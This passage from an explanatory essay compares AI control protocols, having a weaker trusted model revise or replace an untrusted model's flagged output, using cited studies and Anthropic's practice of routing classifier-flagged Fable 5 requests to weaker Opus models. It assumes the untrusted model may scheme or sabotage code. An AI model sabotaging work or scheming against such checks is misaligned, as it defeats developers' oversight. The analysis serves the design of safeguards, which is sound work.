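Zhang and Shrestha also had the two models answer independently and used a simple selector to choose between the answers. This was 2.7 points more accurate on average than having the weaker model revise the stronger one's answer, and it cost less. A developer could have the trusted model write its own attempt before it sees the untrusted model's work. The attempt has to be a separate step, because telling the reviser to commit to its own answer first did not make that answer independent when the other model's answer was already in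 the prompt.

In trusted editing, the reviser at least knows that an output is suspicious. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) separates the ability to correct an error from the ability to notice it by telling models that their previous answer was wrong. How often they found the right answer varied by model. The questions had four options, so a model that ruled out its first answer and guessed among the rest would be right a third of the time.

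A model's size does not reliably predict how well it can repair flawed work. *ReDraft, Don't Just Distill* (2026) had models repair wrong answers to tasks such as reading a clock, with a correct solution to consult. Brief instructions worked well for models with 32 and 72 billion parameters but less well for those with 3 and 7 billion. However, *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (2026) found no simple ordering by size when models revised texts to meet precise requirements such as an exact length. Starting from identical drafts, Llama 3.1 8B succeeded 42.5 to 77.1 percentage points more often than the six models compared with it. Developers should therefore test repair on the kind of work the trusted model will edit.

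### Claude Fable 5 and its stand-ins

Anthropic uses replacement on a large scale. When it launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it added classifiers that detect potential misuse and had Claude Opus 4.8 answer the flagged requests instead. This protects against misuse by users, whereas defer-to-trusted protects against the model itself. But both give up some skill by handing work to a model that is less able to cause harm.

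According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, as of October 2026 a weaker model answers requests to Fable 5 that classifiers flag. Opus 5 answers those in biology, chemistry and the life sciences, and Opus 4.8 answers those about offensive cybersecurity. Attempts to extract Fable 5's abilities for use in training other models and a narrow set of requests about developing advanced language models can also cause a switch. The classifiers read files and search results as well as the user's message, so something the user never typed can cause a switch. Users see a notice, and the weaker model stays selected until they change it back.

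At first, Anthropic limited Fable 5's help on requests about developing advanced models and did not tell users. Willison reported that, after complaints, Anthropic replaced this with a visible switch to another model. Users who can see the switch know that the answer may be worse and can decide whether to rely on it.

At launch, Anthropic wrote that the safeguards triggered in less than 5 percent of sessions on average. In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reported that a retrained classifier had reduced biology-related switches by about 85 percent in the company's tests. Neither that post nor the current help page gives a new overall rate.

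Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 also hand some cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8, and that Opus 5.5 hands some biology requests to Opus 5. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Opus 5 hands over cybersecurity requests less often than Fable 5, but the help page gives no rate. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, the company reroutes suspicious requests from GPT-5.3-Codex to the less cyber-capable GPT-5.2. OpenAI expected this to affect a "very small portion" of traffic but published no figure.

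### What replacement costs

As in the shop calculation, replacement lowers the average success rate by the share of tasks flagged times the difference between the two models' success rates on those tasks. The closest published comparison of Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 is a general score, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks. Fable 5 scored four points higher than Opus 4.8 on it, according to *Behold Mythos!*. If Opus 4.8 handled 5 percent of the work, the average score would fall by 0.05 × 4 = 0.2 points.

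The true figure could be lower, because the 5 percent is an upper limit and counts sessions, not requests. It could also be higher, because Anthropic chose the stand-ins for being less capable in dangerous fields, so Fable 5's lead is likely largest on the flagged requests. With a hypothetical lead of 30 points on those requests, the average loss would be 1.5 points.

An average also doesn't show how the loss of usefulness differs between users. Anthropic does not recommend Fable 5 for professional biology research because so many of those requests go to another model. A virologist may therefore lose most of the benefit of Fable 5, while most users lose nothing.

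Under the formula, developers can reduce the loss of usefulness by flagging fewer requests or by using a more capable stand-in. Flagging 85 percent fewer requests reduces the loss as much as using a stand-in that closes 85 percent of the capability gap, if the gap is the same on every request. In practice, flagging fewer requests probably helps less than that, because the requests that still cause a switch are the more advanced ones.

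Anthropic also splits the two jobs, using a small classifier to flag requests and a large general model to answer them. A developer using defer-to-trusted could do the same, and would then need a strong trusted model only for the work that the classifier flags.

### Repair and replacement compared

Xiang and colleagues tested both approaches on the same tasks. Compared with Opus 4.7 alone, the success rate was 8.6 points lower when GPT-5.5 revised every program and 19.8 points lower when GPT-5.5 did all the work. If GPT-5.5 handled a random 5 percent of the programs, the success rate would fall by 0.05 × 8.6 = 0.4 points with revision and 0.05 × 19.8 = 1.0 point with replacement. Revision therefore kept more of the stronger model's skill, but seven of Opus 4.7's ten failing programs still failed after GPT-5.5 revised them.

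As the weaker model improves, the loss from replacing the stronger model's work shrinks faster than the loss from revising it. If the gap in success rates narrows by 10 points, replacing an output loses 10 points less. In Zhang and Shrestha's study, a gap that was 10 points narrower was associated with only about 1.5 points less loss from a weaker model's revisions. This is a trend across different pairs of models, so improving one particular reviser might have a different effect.

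When the two models score almost the same, replacing the stronger model's work with the weaker model's lowers performance very little, but having the weaker model revise that work can still make it worse. Of the 26 cases in which a weaker model revised the work of a model less than 8 points ahead of it, 7 ended significantly worse than the stronger model alone and 7 ended better.

A stronger trusted model should also repair more faults. But if the 17 and 40 percent figures for weaker and stronger revisers apply here, even a reviser stronger than the author would leave many faults that the reviser could have avoided by working alone. Replacing the flagged output removes it however strong the trusted model is, and a stronger trusted model also makes fewer errors of its own.

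Developers can't strengthen the replacement model indefinitely. Opus 5 can replace Fable 5 on biology because Anthropic considers it less capable of dangerous work in that field. Opus 5.5 is more capable there, so it needs its own replacement. A trusted model has a similar limit, since it must remain too weak to scheme.

In the shop calculation, the case for editing with the stronger trusted model depended on the assumption that it repairs 95 percent of the faults it flags. If it repaired only 30 percent, as GPT-5.5 did with Opus 4.7's failures, the break-even λ would fall from 0.34 to about 0.02, and most developers worried about sabotage would do better to defer. But GPT-5.5 had to find subtle errors in difficult algorithms with no hint that anything was wrong. Adding a staff check to a function that the trusted model has already flagged should be much easier, so the repair rate for such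 faults could be far above 30 percent.
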